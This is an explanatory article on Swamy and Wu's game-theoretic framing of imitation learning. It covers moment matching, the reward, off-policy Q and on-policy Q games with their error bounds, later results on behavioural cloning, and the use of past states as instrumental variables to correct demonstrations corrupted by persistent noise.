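# Zhiwei Steven Wu and Gokul Swamy's game-theoretic approach to imitation learning

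## Imitation learning and why it can be treated as a game

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task, such as driving a car, flying a drone or playing Go, from recordings of an expert doing it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that a designer writes. Imitation learning doesn't need a hand-written reward, which is useful because a good one is hard to write for many tasks. Most adults can drive, for example, but few could write a formula that trades speed against comfort and the risk of a scrape.

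*Of Moments and Matching* (2021), by Gokul Swamy, Sanjiban Choudhury, J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell and Zhiwei Steven Wu, treats imitation as a game between two players. The learner chooses how to behave, and the discriminator looks for the measure on which the learner's behaviour differs most from the expert's. If even that difference is small, the learner does about as well as the expert. Wu and Bagnell later co-chaired the committee for Swamy's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), whose first part is a version of the paper.

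### The basic terms

Swamy's plain-language article *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021) uses the example of a car that learns to drive round a track from a human driver. Cameras and sensors record what the driver sees and does. The *state* is the car's situation at one moment, here the camera image. The *action* is the angle of the wheel and the pressure on the pedals. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one episode. A car that adjusts its steering ten times a second on a 100-second lap has a horizon of 1,000.

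A *reward function* r assigns a number to each state-action pair, perhaps high for fast progress down the middle of the road and low for touching the barrier. Imitation learning assumes that such a function exists and that the learner never observes it. J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode. The *imitation gap* is J(expert) − J(learner), and the aim is to reduce it to zero.

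The *value function* V(s) is the total reward a policy can expect from state s to the end of the episode. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected total if the next action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. Suppose the expert, entering a bend, can expect 40 more points before the end of the lap, so V is 40. If a passenger grabs the wheel, turns it too far for a single step and lets go, the expected total might drop to 37, which is Q for the passenger's action. The difference Q − V, here −3, is the *advantage* of that action.

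### Copying the expert, asking the expert, inferring a reward

The simplest method is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's actions from the recorded states. It needs only the recordings, so the learner doesn't have to practise on a track or consult the expert. Its weakness is that the learner's own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a cloned driver drifts half a metre wide on a bend. A good driver's recordings contain few images from that position, so the clone is likely to choose badly again and move still further from anything in the data. Researchers call these *compounding errors*. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states may make as many as T²ε mistakes when it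 acts for an episode of T steps.

More recordings do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, and counted how often the kart fell off. With cloning, recording more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake.

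Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which requires an *interactive expert*, one who remains available throughout training. In each round, the current policy drives a lap, and the expert gives the correct action for each state it reached. DAgger adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the full dataset with supervised learning. The data thus come to cover the states the learner actually reaches. With one lap per round, or about 1,000 data points, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its data never showed Mario right up against one. The cloned controller often got stuck in that position, while the controllers that trained on their own mistakes learned to get free.

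*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would account for the expert's behaviour and trains the policy on that reward. But many rewards account for the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any driving optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and colleagues, 2008) dealt with this ambiguity for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as miles of motorway or the number of hard left turns. In its model, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so routes with equal reward are equally likely. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the expert's average features, so it adds no preferences the data do not require. Training adjusts the weights until the model's average features equal the expert's, at which point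 the two also earn the same average reward, whatever the true weights are.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. The best rival model of driver preferences reached 77.7%, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning preferences, and only about one percentage point came from the entropy principle.

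A learner that relies on hand-picked features can match only what those features describe. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method of the same name, GAIL, that replaces the features with a neural network. In each round, the policy acts in the environment, the network learns to tell the resulting state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy takes a small reinforcement learning step towards behaviour that the network classes as the expert's. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and two feature-based methods on nine simulated control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never passed 60% of expert performance. Cloning did better on one task, a reaching arm. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

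These methods differ in the access they presuppose.

| Method | Recordings of the expert | Practice in the environment | Expert on call during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Yes | Yes, or a known model of it | No |
| GAIL | Yes | Yes | No |
| DAgger | Yes, in the first round | Yes | Yes |

### Adding up the cost of each deviation

To compare such methods one needs a way to convert differences in single actions into a difference in total reward. The standard tool is the *performance difference lemma*, which Swamy credits to Sham Kakade and John Langford (2002). For any two policies π and π′ in the same environment,

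J(π) − J(π′) = the expected sum, over an episode in which π acts, of A′(s, a) at each step,

where A′ is the advantage function of π′.

If π is the learner and π′ is the expert, the imitation gap is the sum of the losses at each step of the learner's lap. The loss at a step is how much worse the expert would do if it had to continue from the learner's action instead of its own. If, by this measure, the learner loses 3 points by turning in too early on one bend and 5 by braking late on another, and otherwise does what the expert would do, it finishes 8 points behind.

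To prove the lemma, suppose the learner drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. The expert drives the whole lap when t = 0, and the learner does when t = T. Moving the handover one step later changes a single decision, and the expected change in total reward is the advantage of that decision. Summing these T changes gives the lemma. The same mistake can reduce the total reward by very different amounts, depending on where it happens. A wobble on a wide straight loses almost no reward, because the expert could correct it at once, but a wobble beside a drop may lose the reward for the rest of the lap.

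The lemma also holds with the roles of learner and expert swapped. The sum then runs over the states of the expert's lap and uses the learner's Q-function. Those states can be read from recorded laps, without any practice, but the learner's Q-function, like the reward, is unknown. Swamy and colleagues use the lemma in both directions.

### Zero-sum games and no-regret learning

In a *two-player zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. The first player picks x to minimize the second player's payoff U(x, y), and the second picks y to maximize it. A pair of choices is an *approximate equilibrium* if neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own choice.

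One way to compute such a pair is to have the players play repeatedly, with one of them using a *no-regret algorithm*. In each round, the algorithm chooses an option and only then receives the loss of every option. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero for any sequence of losses, even if an opponent chooses them to make it perform badly.

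Swamy illustrates the idea with three options and two possible loss functions:

| | Loss function 1 | Loss function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the opponent alternates between the two loss functions. A learner that always picks whatever would have been best in the previous round chooses option 2 after seeing loss function 1, then faces loss function 2 and incurs a loss of 1. It then switches to option 1 and incurs the same loss again. Its average loss is 1, while always choosing option 3 would have given it a loss of 0.01 per round. According to Swamy, a no-regret algorithm must eventually settle on option 3, which is never the best in any single round but is by far the best over the whole run. Algorithms usually achieve no regret by changing slowly and steadily, so that no single round affects them much. Several familiar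 procedures, including gradient descent on convex losses, are no-regret under suitable conditions. Ross and colleagues pointed out that DAgger is too, because refitting to all past data is the no-regret method known as Follow-The-Leader.

In imitation learning, the learner chooses a policy and the discriminator chooses a candidate reward f from some class F. The payoff is the imitation gap there would be if f were the true reward. The learner updates its policy with a no-regret algorithm, and in every round the discriminator plays its *best response*, the candidate that makes the current gap largest. If the learner's average regret after N rounds is at most δ, then the average of those worst-case gaps is at most δ above the best fixed policy's average gap against the same candidates. The expert's policy has a gap of zero against all of them, so the average worst-case gap is at most δ, and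 at least one of the N policies has a worst-case gap of δ or less. This argument requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which Swamy and colleagues assume.

Wu had already used the same pairing in research on fairness, as fourth author of *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017). In that paper, a Learner picks a classifier, and an Auditor searches a very large class of subgroups for the one the classifier treats most unevenly. For example, a classifier that gives positive labels only to black men and white women looks fair by race and by sex, but it gives none to black women or white men. In one of the paper's two algorithms, a no-regret Learner plays against a best-responding Auditor. In imitation learning, candidate rewards take the place of the subgroups.

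### Why the worst candidate covers the true reward

The learner does not know the true reward r, but if r belongs to F, the gap under r cannot exceed the largest gap under any member of F:

J(expert) − J(learner), under r ≤ the largest such gap over all f in F.

Suppose the candidate reward functions are progress along the track, clearance from the barrier, and any weighted average of the two. The expert scores 80 on progress and 60 on clearance, and the learner scores 78 and 59. The largest gap is 2, so the learner is at most 2 points behind on whichever mixture the expert cared about, and we don't need to find out which one that was.

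This reasoning predates the 2021 paper. In 2007, Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* posed imitation as a zero-sum game in which an apprentice picks a policy and the environment picks a reward, defined by weights on k known features. Their algorithm uses a no-regret method to choose the reward instead of the policy. This method, multiplicative weights, shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice does badly relative to the expert, and the apprentice responds with an optimal or nearly optimal policy for the current weights. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that the 2007 paper builds on.

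Syed and Schapire also allowed the apprentice to beat the expert. They assumed that the sign of every feature is known, so a higher score on a feature is never worse. A policy that scores higher than the expert on all features is then better under any weights consistent with that assumption. Swamy and colleagues don't assume this. In their game, if f is a candidate then so is −f, so any departure from the expert's scores, even an improvement, counts against the learner under one of the two, and the learner can at best tie with the expert.

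Both versions depend on the choice of F. Fixing a single measure of difference in advance can fail badly if the measure is poorly chosen. Swamy gives the example of a driver who swerves left round a tree in half the recordings and right in the other half. A learner that matches the average action will drive straight into the tree. Ho and Ermon point out that if the class is too small to contain the true objective, a learner can match the expert on every function in it and still fail to imitate. If the class instead contains every function of state and action, the learner must reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly, and so must avoid any state-action pair missing from the finite set of recordings.

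## Matching the expert's moments: what each kind of feedback can guarantee (2021)

A *moment* is the expected value, under a policy, of some function of states and actions. A driver's average speed is a moment, as is the expected number of times per lap the car touches the barrier. Each candidate reward also gives a moment. Swamy and colleagues distinguish three ways of comparing moments, which differ in whether the learner can practise and whether it can question the expert, and prove what each can guarantee.

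All three compute an *integral probability metric*, a distance between two distributions P₁ and P₂. It is the largest value of E[f under P₁] − E[f under P₂] over all functions f in a class F. The metric needs only two averages of f, which are easy to estimate from samples. Some other distances need the average of an exponential of f, which is hard to estimate from a few demonstrations.

### Three games

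In the *reward game*, the discriminator picks a candidate reward f with values between −1 and 1. The payoff is

U₁ = (1/T) × (the expert's expected total of f over an episode − the learner's expected total).

The learner has to practise in the environment, because its total depends on the states it reaches.

The *off-policy Q game* applies the performance difference lemma to the expert's episodes. The discriminator picks f from the Q-functions that the learner's possible policies could have, which range from −T to T. The payoff is

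U₂ = (1/T) × (the expected sum, over the expert's episodes, of f(s, expert's action) − f(s, learner's action)).

Recordings are enough to compute this.

The *on-policy Q game* sums the same difference over the learner's own episodes, with f drawn from the expert's possible Q-functions. The learner must therefore practise with access to an interactive expert.

The bound for the reward game takes a few lines to prove. Suppose the learner has found a policy for which U₁ is at most ε, whatever the discriminator picks. Swamy and colleagues scale the candidates by half, so the class contains r/2, where r is the true reward. Then

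J(expert) − J(learner) = 2T × U₁(learner, r/2) ≤ 2T × (the largest U₁ over all f) ≤ 2εT.

In the off-policy Q game, the true Q-function can be T times as large as a one-step reward. It is divided by 2T to fit the same scale, and reversing that division gives a bound of 2εT². In the on-policy Q game, the range of the payoff is proportional to H, the most that one wrong action can reduce the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. With ε as a fraction of that range, the bound is εHT.

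| Game | Episodes examined | Needed besides recordings | Order of the bound | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learner's and expert's | Practice | εT | Maximum-entropy IRL, GAIL |
| Off-policy Q | Expert's | Nothing | εT² | Behavioural cloning |
| On-policy Q | Learner's | Practice and an interactive expert | εHT | DAgger |

These bounds hold for any algorithm that solves the game in question.

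### Falling off a cliff

An environment called CLIFF shows that the first two bounds can't be improved in general. The agent walks along an edge. A safe action takes it one step further, and an unsafe action drops it into a state it can never leave. The agent loses 1 point for taking the unsafe action and another for each step it spends in that state. The expert never takes the unsafe action.

Let T = 100 and ε = 0.001. In the reward game, a learner that falls at the first step with probability 0.001 has an error of about 0.001, because the discriminator can penalize the fall and all 99 steps at the bottom. Its expected loss is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points. In the off-policy Q game, the comparison covers only the expert's states, none of which is at the bottom, so a learner that falls at the first step with probability εT = 0.1 also has an error of about 0.1/100 = 0.001. Its expected loss is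 0.1 × 100 = 10 points.

The same ε is much harder to reach in the reward game, so switching games does not cut the loss a hundredfold. The learner that falls with probability 0.1 would have an error of about 0.1 in the reward game, and it would have to fall a hundred times less often to reach 0.001. The search can also be harder, since the number of possible episodes may grow exponentially with T.

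### When mistakes can be undone

The constant H measures *recoverability*. A problem is H-recoverable if

|f(s, a) − the average of f(s, a′) over the expert's actions a′| < H

for every state s, every action a and every f among the expert's candidate Q-functions. The passenger who grabbed the wheel for one step cost the driver 3 points, so H in that example would have to exceed 3.

In an environment called LOOP, the aim is to spend time in one particular state, but the learner may enter another state that the recordings leave out. A cloned policy's errors may compound there until the episode ends. An expert who always heads for the target state returns to it immediately, so H is 1 and the on-policy bound is εT. In CLIFF, nobody can return, so H is as large as T and the on-policy bound is no better than the off-policy one.

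When mistakes are irreversible, a learner's loss can grow quadratically with the horizon T even if it has access to an interactive expert. Lemma 7 of the paper shows this in an environment with a good state and a bad state that has no exit. The expert always stays in the good state, while the learner takes the wrong action and leaves it with probability κ at each step. The expected loss is of order κT². With κ = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner loses about 4.8 points on average. To keep the loss linear in T, κ would have to shrink in proportion to 1/T. The lemma is consistent with the εT bound for reward matching, because keeping ε constant in this environment already requires κ to shrink this way.

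### AdVIL, AdRIL and DAeQuIL

Swamy and colleagues prove that, given procedures that carry out each player's move, they can find a δ-approximate equilibrium of any of the games in a number of rounds polynomial in 1/δ and T. In *primal* methods, the learner is the no-regret player, and in *dual* methods, such as Syed and Schapire's algorithm, the discriminator is. In a dual method, the responding policy also gets a bonus for entropy (randomness in its actions), because otherwise it could change abruptly from round to round. The paper turns these schemes into one practical algorithm for each game.

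**AdVIL** (Adversarial Value-moment Imitation Learning) is a primal algorithm for the off-policy Q game. At each iteration, it samples a batch of recorded states and compares f at the learner's actions with f at the expert's. It then updates f one step to increase the difference and the policy one step to reduce it. In the experiments, the learning rate for f was a hundred times that for the policy, so f stayed close to a best response.

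**AdRIL** (Adversarial Reward-moment Imitation Learning) is a dual algorithm for the reward game. It computes the discriminator's function with a formula instead of training a network. In the simplest version, the reward in round k is 1 at each recorded expert state-action pair, a negative amount proportional to 1/k at pairs from the learner's earlier episodes, and 0 elsewhere. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on this reward, then AdRIL adds the new episodes to the old ones and recomputes the reward. SQIL, an earlier method, is similar but never updates its reward.

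**DAeQuIL** (DAgger-esque Qu-moment Imitation Learning) extends DAgger to the on-policy Q game. It starts from a cloned policy and collects the expert's corrections as DAgger does. In each round, the discriminator also picks the function on which the learner's actions and the expert's differ most. DAeQuIL stores that function with the round's states and uses it to score the policy on those states every time it retrains the policy later.

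Swamy and colleagues tested AdVIL and AdRIL on HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated walking robots in the PyBullet physics suite. They ran each algorithm five times and averaged each score over ten episodes. AdVIL matched cloning and ValueDICE, an earlier offline method, on most tasks. It needed 50,000 training steps on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, compared with 500,000 for ValueDICE, but its policy could collapse if training continued. AdRIL beat GAIL on both robots and did not collapse as SQIL did, but it depended on careful tuning of how often the reward changed.

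With 25 expert episodes, cloning nearly matched the expert on both tasks, scoring 2,083 to the expert's 2,154 on HalfCheetah and 2,526 to 2,585 on Ant. These experiments are therefore a weak test of the T² penalty. They do show that practice can replace demonstrations, since AdRIL learned a strong HalfCheetah policy from far fewer of them than cloning needed.

DAeQuIL did about as well as DAgger at landing a simulated rocket, a task that cloning alone almost solves. It did much better in ten trials of flying a drone through a simulated forest with one layout. The expert swerved to either side, so DAgger, which fitted the average action, hit the first tree. DAeQuIL used two hand-chosen functions, a warning of an imminent crash and the size of the change in heading, so it learned to turn sharply in either direction. The result shows the value of well-chosen moments, but DAeQuIL also benefited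 from the operator's knowledge of which features mattered, which DAgger lacked.

### Matching a noisy record

The 2021 bounds assume that the learner knows the expert's moments exactly. In *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022), Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues studied the case where the learner has only n demonstrations. They found that matching the recorded averages as closely as possible can be a mistake.

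Suppose the expert always takes the same action, which leads to a good state or a bad one with equal probability, and the agent then stays there. In 100 demonstrations, 55 might end in the bad state by chance. Cloning learns the expert's action and does as well as the expert. A moment-matching learner tries to reach the bad state 55% of the time, and may choose an action the expert never took to do so. With T = 100 and one point per step in the good state, it would then score about 5 points less than the expert.

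The worst-case gap is of order T/√n for this kind of matching and T²/n for cloning, because cloning errors may compound. The paper's method, *replay estimation*, achieves the smaller of T^1.5/n and T/√n in problems with a finite set of states. With T = 100 and n = 1,000, and ignoring constants and the number of states, these formulas give gaps of about 10 points for cloning, 3.2 for matching and 1 for replay estimation. Cloning and plain matching would both need about 10,000 demonstrations to reach 1 point.

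Replay estimation splits the demonstrations in two and trains a cloned policy on one half. It runs the clone many times in a simulator to average out randomness in the environment. A scoring rule rates from 0 to 1 how much to trust the clone in each state, and the product of the scores so far gives the weight of the simulated data at that point in the episode. The other half of the demonstrations supplies the rest of the estimate. The learner then matches the resulting smoother moments. In simulated walking and hopping tasks with added noise, replay estimation improved on plain moment matching. When the experimenters disturbed the starting positions instead, both methods beat cloning.

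### Must offline cloning compound its errors?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the view that learning from recordings alone carries a penalty of T². They study cloning with the *log loss*, which picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite policy class Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

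J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The horizon doesn't appear. If each step can earn up to 1 point, then R = T and the bound is linear in T.

The proof considers whole episodes. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. An episode without a disagreement loses nothing, and any other loses at most R, so the gap is at most Rρ. The learner and expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to control ρ, and minimizing the log loss does so at a rate of 1/n whatever the horizon.

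This is compatible with the bound of εT². In CLIFF, a learner that falls with probability 0.1 disagrees with the expert in one episode in ten and loses 10 points, by either calculation. The off-policy Q game averages that single slip over 100 steps, giving an error of 0.001. The 2021 bound converts a per-step error into lost reward, while the 2024 bound counts the demonstrations needed to make the error small. The 2024 result does contradict a common inference from the older theory, that the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs must grow with T².

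Foster and colleagues' linear rate depends on two assumptions. The policy class must contain the expert, and its complexity must not grow with T. The second assumption can hold when one network chooses the action at every step. If the policy can be different at every step, the T² penalty returns, so the replay paper's worst case for cloning still stands. They also prove that, without further assumptions on the class, no interactive method can improve on the linear rate for deterministic experts, even when every mistake is easy to undo. If the expert acts randomly, any method, interactive or not, may need on the order of T² demonstrations.

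They show that interaction can still help by constructing a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to learn but the second can correct any error. DAgger solves it in a few episodes, while an offline learner that must choose from the given class needs more demonstrations the harder the first step is to learn. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the loss relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so the first assumption held by design.

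When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a learner that steers at 10.01° where the expert steers at 10° has made almost no error but still counts as disagreeing, so ρ can be 1 even for an excellent imitator. The 2024 theorem remains true for deterministic policies of this kind but gives no useful bound. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that errors can then compound exponentially. They construct tasks in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly. In these tasks, a learner with only recordings can fit the expert's actions to within a small error, but its loss when it acts can be of order 1.05^T times that error, up to a ceiling. At T = 100 the factor is about 130.

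The construction uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert's behaviour is stable in its own environment but unstable in the other, and the recordings don't reveal which environment the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly.

The result applies to any offline method that returns a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid exponential growth in error. Cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough. If the environment itself is unstable, no offline method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

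Simchowitz and colleagues' findings are also consistent with the 2021 bound, which they treat as the general principle behind their positive results. Those results apply when the learner's Q-function changes only gradually with the action. In their hard tasks the Q-function can be exponentially steep, so a small error in the actions does not guarantee a small ε in the off-policy Q game. Their lower bound does not cover learners that practise in the environment, which strengthens the 2021 paper's case for interaction.

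### What the 2026 thesis changes

In the author's note to chapter 3 of his thesis, Swamy restates the 2021 paper's aim as a claim that interaction is necessary and sufficient for good decisions. Interaction is necessary because recordings can't show whether a policy recovers from its mistakes in unfamiliar states, but it is sufficient only where recovery is possible, which excludes tasks such as walking along a cliff edge. The chapter mostly sets aside the cost of exploration and explicitly ignores finite-sample issues.

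In reply to Foster and colleagues, Swamy says the thesis focuses on the *misspecified* setting, where the learner's class does not contain the expert. This defence suits the new material better than the old, since the chapter still derives the three original bounds by assuming that the class contains the expert. Swamy also argues that compounding errors are unavoidable in general under misspecification, and cites a follow-up to the 2024 paper, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). The follow-up's conclusion is narrower. It finds little hope that efficient algorithms can do substantially better than an error factor of order T in the worst case, and it leaves open whether interaction could help.

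When the class does contain the expert, one disagreement arises from different ways of measuring how much the expert provides. Swamy cites work by Li and Zhang that counts the actions the expert labels and finds that interaction has an advantage that grows with the horizon. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. Labels are the natural unit when a person corrects a robot one action at a time.

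The main addition is section 3.6, which gives conditions under which inverse reinforcement learning produces a policy that recovers from its mistakes, without assuming that the error per step shrinks as the horizon grows. The simplest is that the policy class contains a policy whose mistakes the expert could easily correct. But this depends on how the expert would behave in states the expert never visits, and that behavior shouldn't matter if the learner copes well there.

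A tighter condition replaces the expert with any third policy, π*, which the learner need not be able to represent. The gap at the solution of the game is at most the sum of two terms, for the best choice of π* and of a learner's policy:

- how far π* falls short of the expert, and
- the total, over the learner's episode, of its disagreement with π* at each step times the most that one wrong action there could cost if π* took over.

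Suppose an expert takes a racing line that the learner can't reproduce, and a more cautious driver finishes 2 points behind the expert. If the learner disagrees with the cautious driver by 0.1 at each of ten steps, and a wrong action at any of those steps loses at most 3 points, the bound on the learner's gap to the expert is 2 + 10 × 0.1 × 3 = 5 points.

If π* is the learner's own policy, the inequality becomes an equality, so the bound is exact for the best π*. For the same reason, the bound offers no independent guarantee until someone identifies a π* that performs nearly as well as the expert and recovers easily from the learner's mistakes.

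## Learning from demonstrations corrupted by persistent noise (2022)

So far, the recorded actions have been the ones the expert intended. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) consider recordings in which persistent noise has altered those actions. Suppose a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter straight while the wind blows from the right. A gust pushes the aircraft left of its line and keeps pushing after it has drifted. In the recordings, being on the left is therefore associated with moving further left, even though the pilot was steering right. A learner that copies this pattern corrects too weakly and swerves more than the pilot did.

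The paper uses *temporally correlated noise* to mean unrecorded disturbances, such as wind, that affect the expert's actions over several successive steps. In another example, a shop may choose its profit margin in response to demand, but the price in its records also changes with the cost of raw materials.

In causal inference, the gust is called a *confounder*, a hidden variable that influences both the input and the output of a regression. Behavioural cloning estimates E[a | s], the average recorded action in state s, but the learner needs E[a | do(s)], the average action an expert would take if placed in s. If each gust affected only one action, the two would be equal because the gusts would average out. When gusts persist, the state is correlated with the gust still blowing, so the two differ, and more recordings only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. DAgger could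 estimate E[a | do(s)] by querying the expert, but Swamy and colleagues want to estimate it from recordings alone.

### The previous state as an instrument

In their model, each disturbance u affects two actions:

a(t) = π(s(t)) + u(t) + u(t−1),

where π is the expert's policy and the disturbances are independent with mean zero. The term u(t−1) is also part of the previous action, a(t−1), which helped to produce the current state s(t). It therefore appears on both sides of any regression of a(t) on s(t).

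*Instrumental variable regression*, a technique from econometrics, removes this kind of bias with the help of a third variable, the *instrument*. An instrument must meet three conditions, and the previous state, s(t−1), meets them all:

- It is independent of the confounder. The aircraft reached s(t−1) before the gust u(t−1) began.
- It affects the output only through the input. The pilot reacts to where the aircraft is now, so its earlier position matters only through its current one.
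- It is related to the input. The earlier position helps to predict the current one.

Swamy (2022) points out in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* that the direction of time automatically provides a valid instrument in this setting. Economists, by contrast, often have to argue at length that their instruments are valid.

A small example, which is an illustration and not from the paper, shows the arithmetic. Let s be the distance from the intended line, let the next state be s + a, and let

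a(t) = −0.5 s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1),

where each u has variance 1. The expert tries to halve the distance at every step. The variance of s settles at 4. The covariance of s(t) and a(t) is −0.5 × 4 + 1 = −1, where the 1 comes from the shared gust. Cloning therefore learns a slope of −1/4 = −0.25, half the expert's correction, however much data it has.

The instrument estimate replaces the current state with the previous one in both covariances:

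Cov(s(t−1), a(t)) / Cov(s(t−1), s(t)) = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5.

This is the expert's slope. The error matters when the policies act because, under the same noise, the variance of the state grows to 8 with the cloned policy, twice what it is with the expert's.

### DoubIL and ResiduIL

A ratio of covariances is not enough to learn a nonlinear policy. In general, the error a(t) − π̂(s(t)) of a learned policy π̂ should average to zero for each value of the previous state. Swamy and colleagues measure violations with the *projected error*, the root mean square of these averages across previous states. They give two ways to minimize it.

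**DoubIL** needs a simulator. It first trains an ordinary cloned policy, which is biased. At each recorded state, it draws an action from that policy and simulates the next state. The simulated states have the right distribution, but the particular gust in the recorded next action did not affect them. DoubIL then trains a second policy to predict the recorded next action from the simulated states.

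The second stage has to average the policy's output over several simulated states for each starting state. In the example above, a plain regression on one simulated state at a time would give a slope of about −0.28, because random variation in the simulated states flattens the line. The paper's pseudocode shows such a regression, but in the experiments DoubIL averaged over four or eight simulated states.

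**ResiduIL** needs only recordings. It is a zero-sum game in which the discriminator tries to predict the policy's remaining error from the previous state. The payoff is

L(π̂, f) = E[2(a(t) − π̂(s(t))) f(s(t−1)) − f(s(t−1))²].

The policy minimizes L and the discriminator f maximizes it. For a fixed policy, the best f(s(t−1)) is the average error given that previous state, and the payoff then equals the squared projected error. If π̂ is the cloned policy from the example and the gusts are normally distributed, the best f is −0.1875 × s(t−1). Against the expert's policy, the best f is 0. Both players take gradient steps that also use the previous gradient, a no-regret method that helps such games converge.

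### The bound and the strength of the instrument

If the projected error is at most ε, the paper proves that

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ cκεT².

The factor κ measures *ill-posedness*, or how much the true root-mean-square error in the actions can exceed the projected error. It is the largest ratio of the true error to the projected error over the policies in the class. In the example, the cloned policy's true error is 0.5 and its projected error is 0.375, so κ = 4/3. If the previous state determined the current one exactly, κ would be 1. The constant c describes how well the noise blurs small differences between actions, and is 1/2 for standard normal noise.

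The proof first converts the projected error into a true error of at most κε, then uses c to bound the difference between the learner's and the expert's noisy actions. The performance difference lemma turns this into a bound on the learner's loss. That bound grows with T² because there are T steps, and a different action at any of them can cause a loss proportional to T. The instrument removes the bias but not this quadratic dependence on the horizon, since the learner still trains only on states the expert visited. With c = 1/2, κ = 4/3, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows a loss of about 6.7 points.

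### Experiments and a test for hidden noise

Swamy and colleagues compared both algorithms with cloning on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and controlling two walking robots (HalfCheetah and Ant). They trained experts by reinforcement learning, then corrupted each action with fresh Gaussian noise plus the noise from the previous step. Each learner received between 10 and 50 expert trajectories, with four runs per setting.

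On LunarLander, for which the paper reports only action errors, DoubIL and ResiduIL came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did, especially with few trajectories. On HalfCheetah and Ant, both methods also earned more reward than cloning, and nearly matched the expert once they had enough data. These experiments test the theory fairly, but under favourable conditions. The noise had exactly the form the model assumes, which guaranteed that the previous state was a valid instrument, and the methods were compared only with cloning.

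Comparing the instrument-based policy with the cloned one also tests for hidden noise. With unlimited data, the cloned action minus the instrument-based action in state s equals the average disturbance given s. In the example this is −0.25s − (−0.5s) = 0.25s, so the noise distorts the data most when the aircraft is far from its line. A large gap between the two policies on a large dataset suggests persistent noise, with the most effect in the states where the policies differ most. With little data, the policies may differ by chance, and if the instrument is invalid, the gap does not measure the noise.

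### Where the method stops working

The method assumes that the noise is added to the expert's action. Without this assumption, recorded demonstrations can only narrow the range of possible expert policies. The 2022 paper lists intensive-care treatment among its examples of persistent noise, but later researchers working on the approach warn against using it in healthcare, where confounding is typically non-linear.

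The expert must also be deterministic, because both algorithms match average actions. If an expert sometimes swerves left around a tree and sometimes right, both algorithms would learn the wrong action, as plain cloning does.

The bound assumes that the learner faces the same kind of noise as the expert did. In calmer air, the learner may do better or worse than the expert did in the recorded flights. If the recordings cover all the states the learner reaches in the new conditions, a learner with zero projected error does as well as the expert would in those conditions.

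The instrument is weaker when the noise lasts longer. If a gust affects many actions, only a state from before the gust is independent of it, and older states predict the current one less well. Swamy and colleagues calculated κ for a brick sliding on a frozen lake and found that it grew with the number of steps each disturbance lasted. Using too recent a state gives the wrong slope. If each gust in the example lasted three actions instead of two, the previous state would give a slope of −0.34, while the state before that would give the correct −0.5, with κ at about 1.8.

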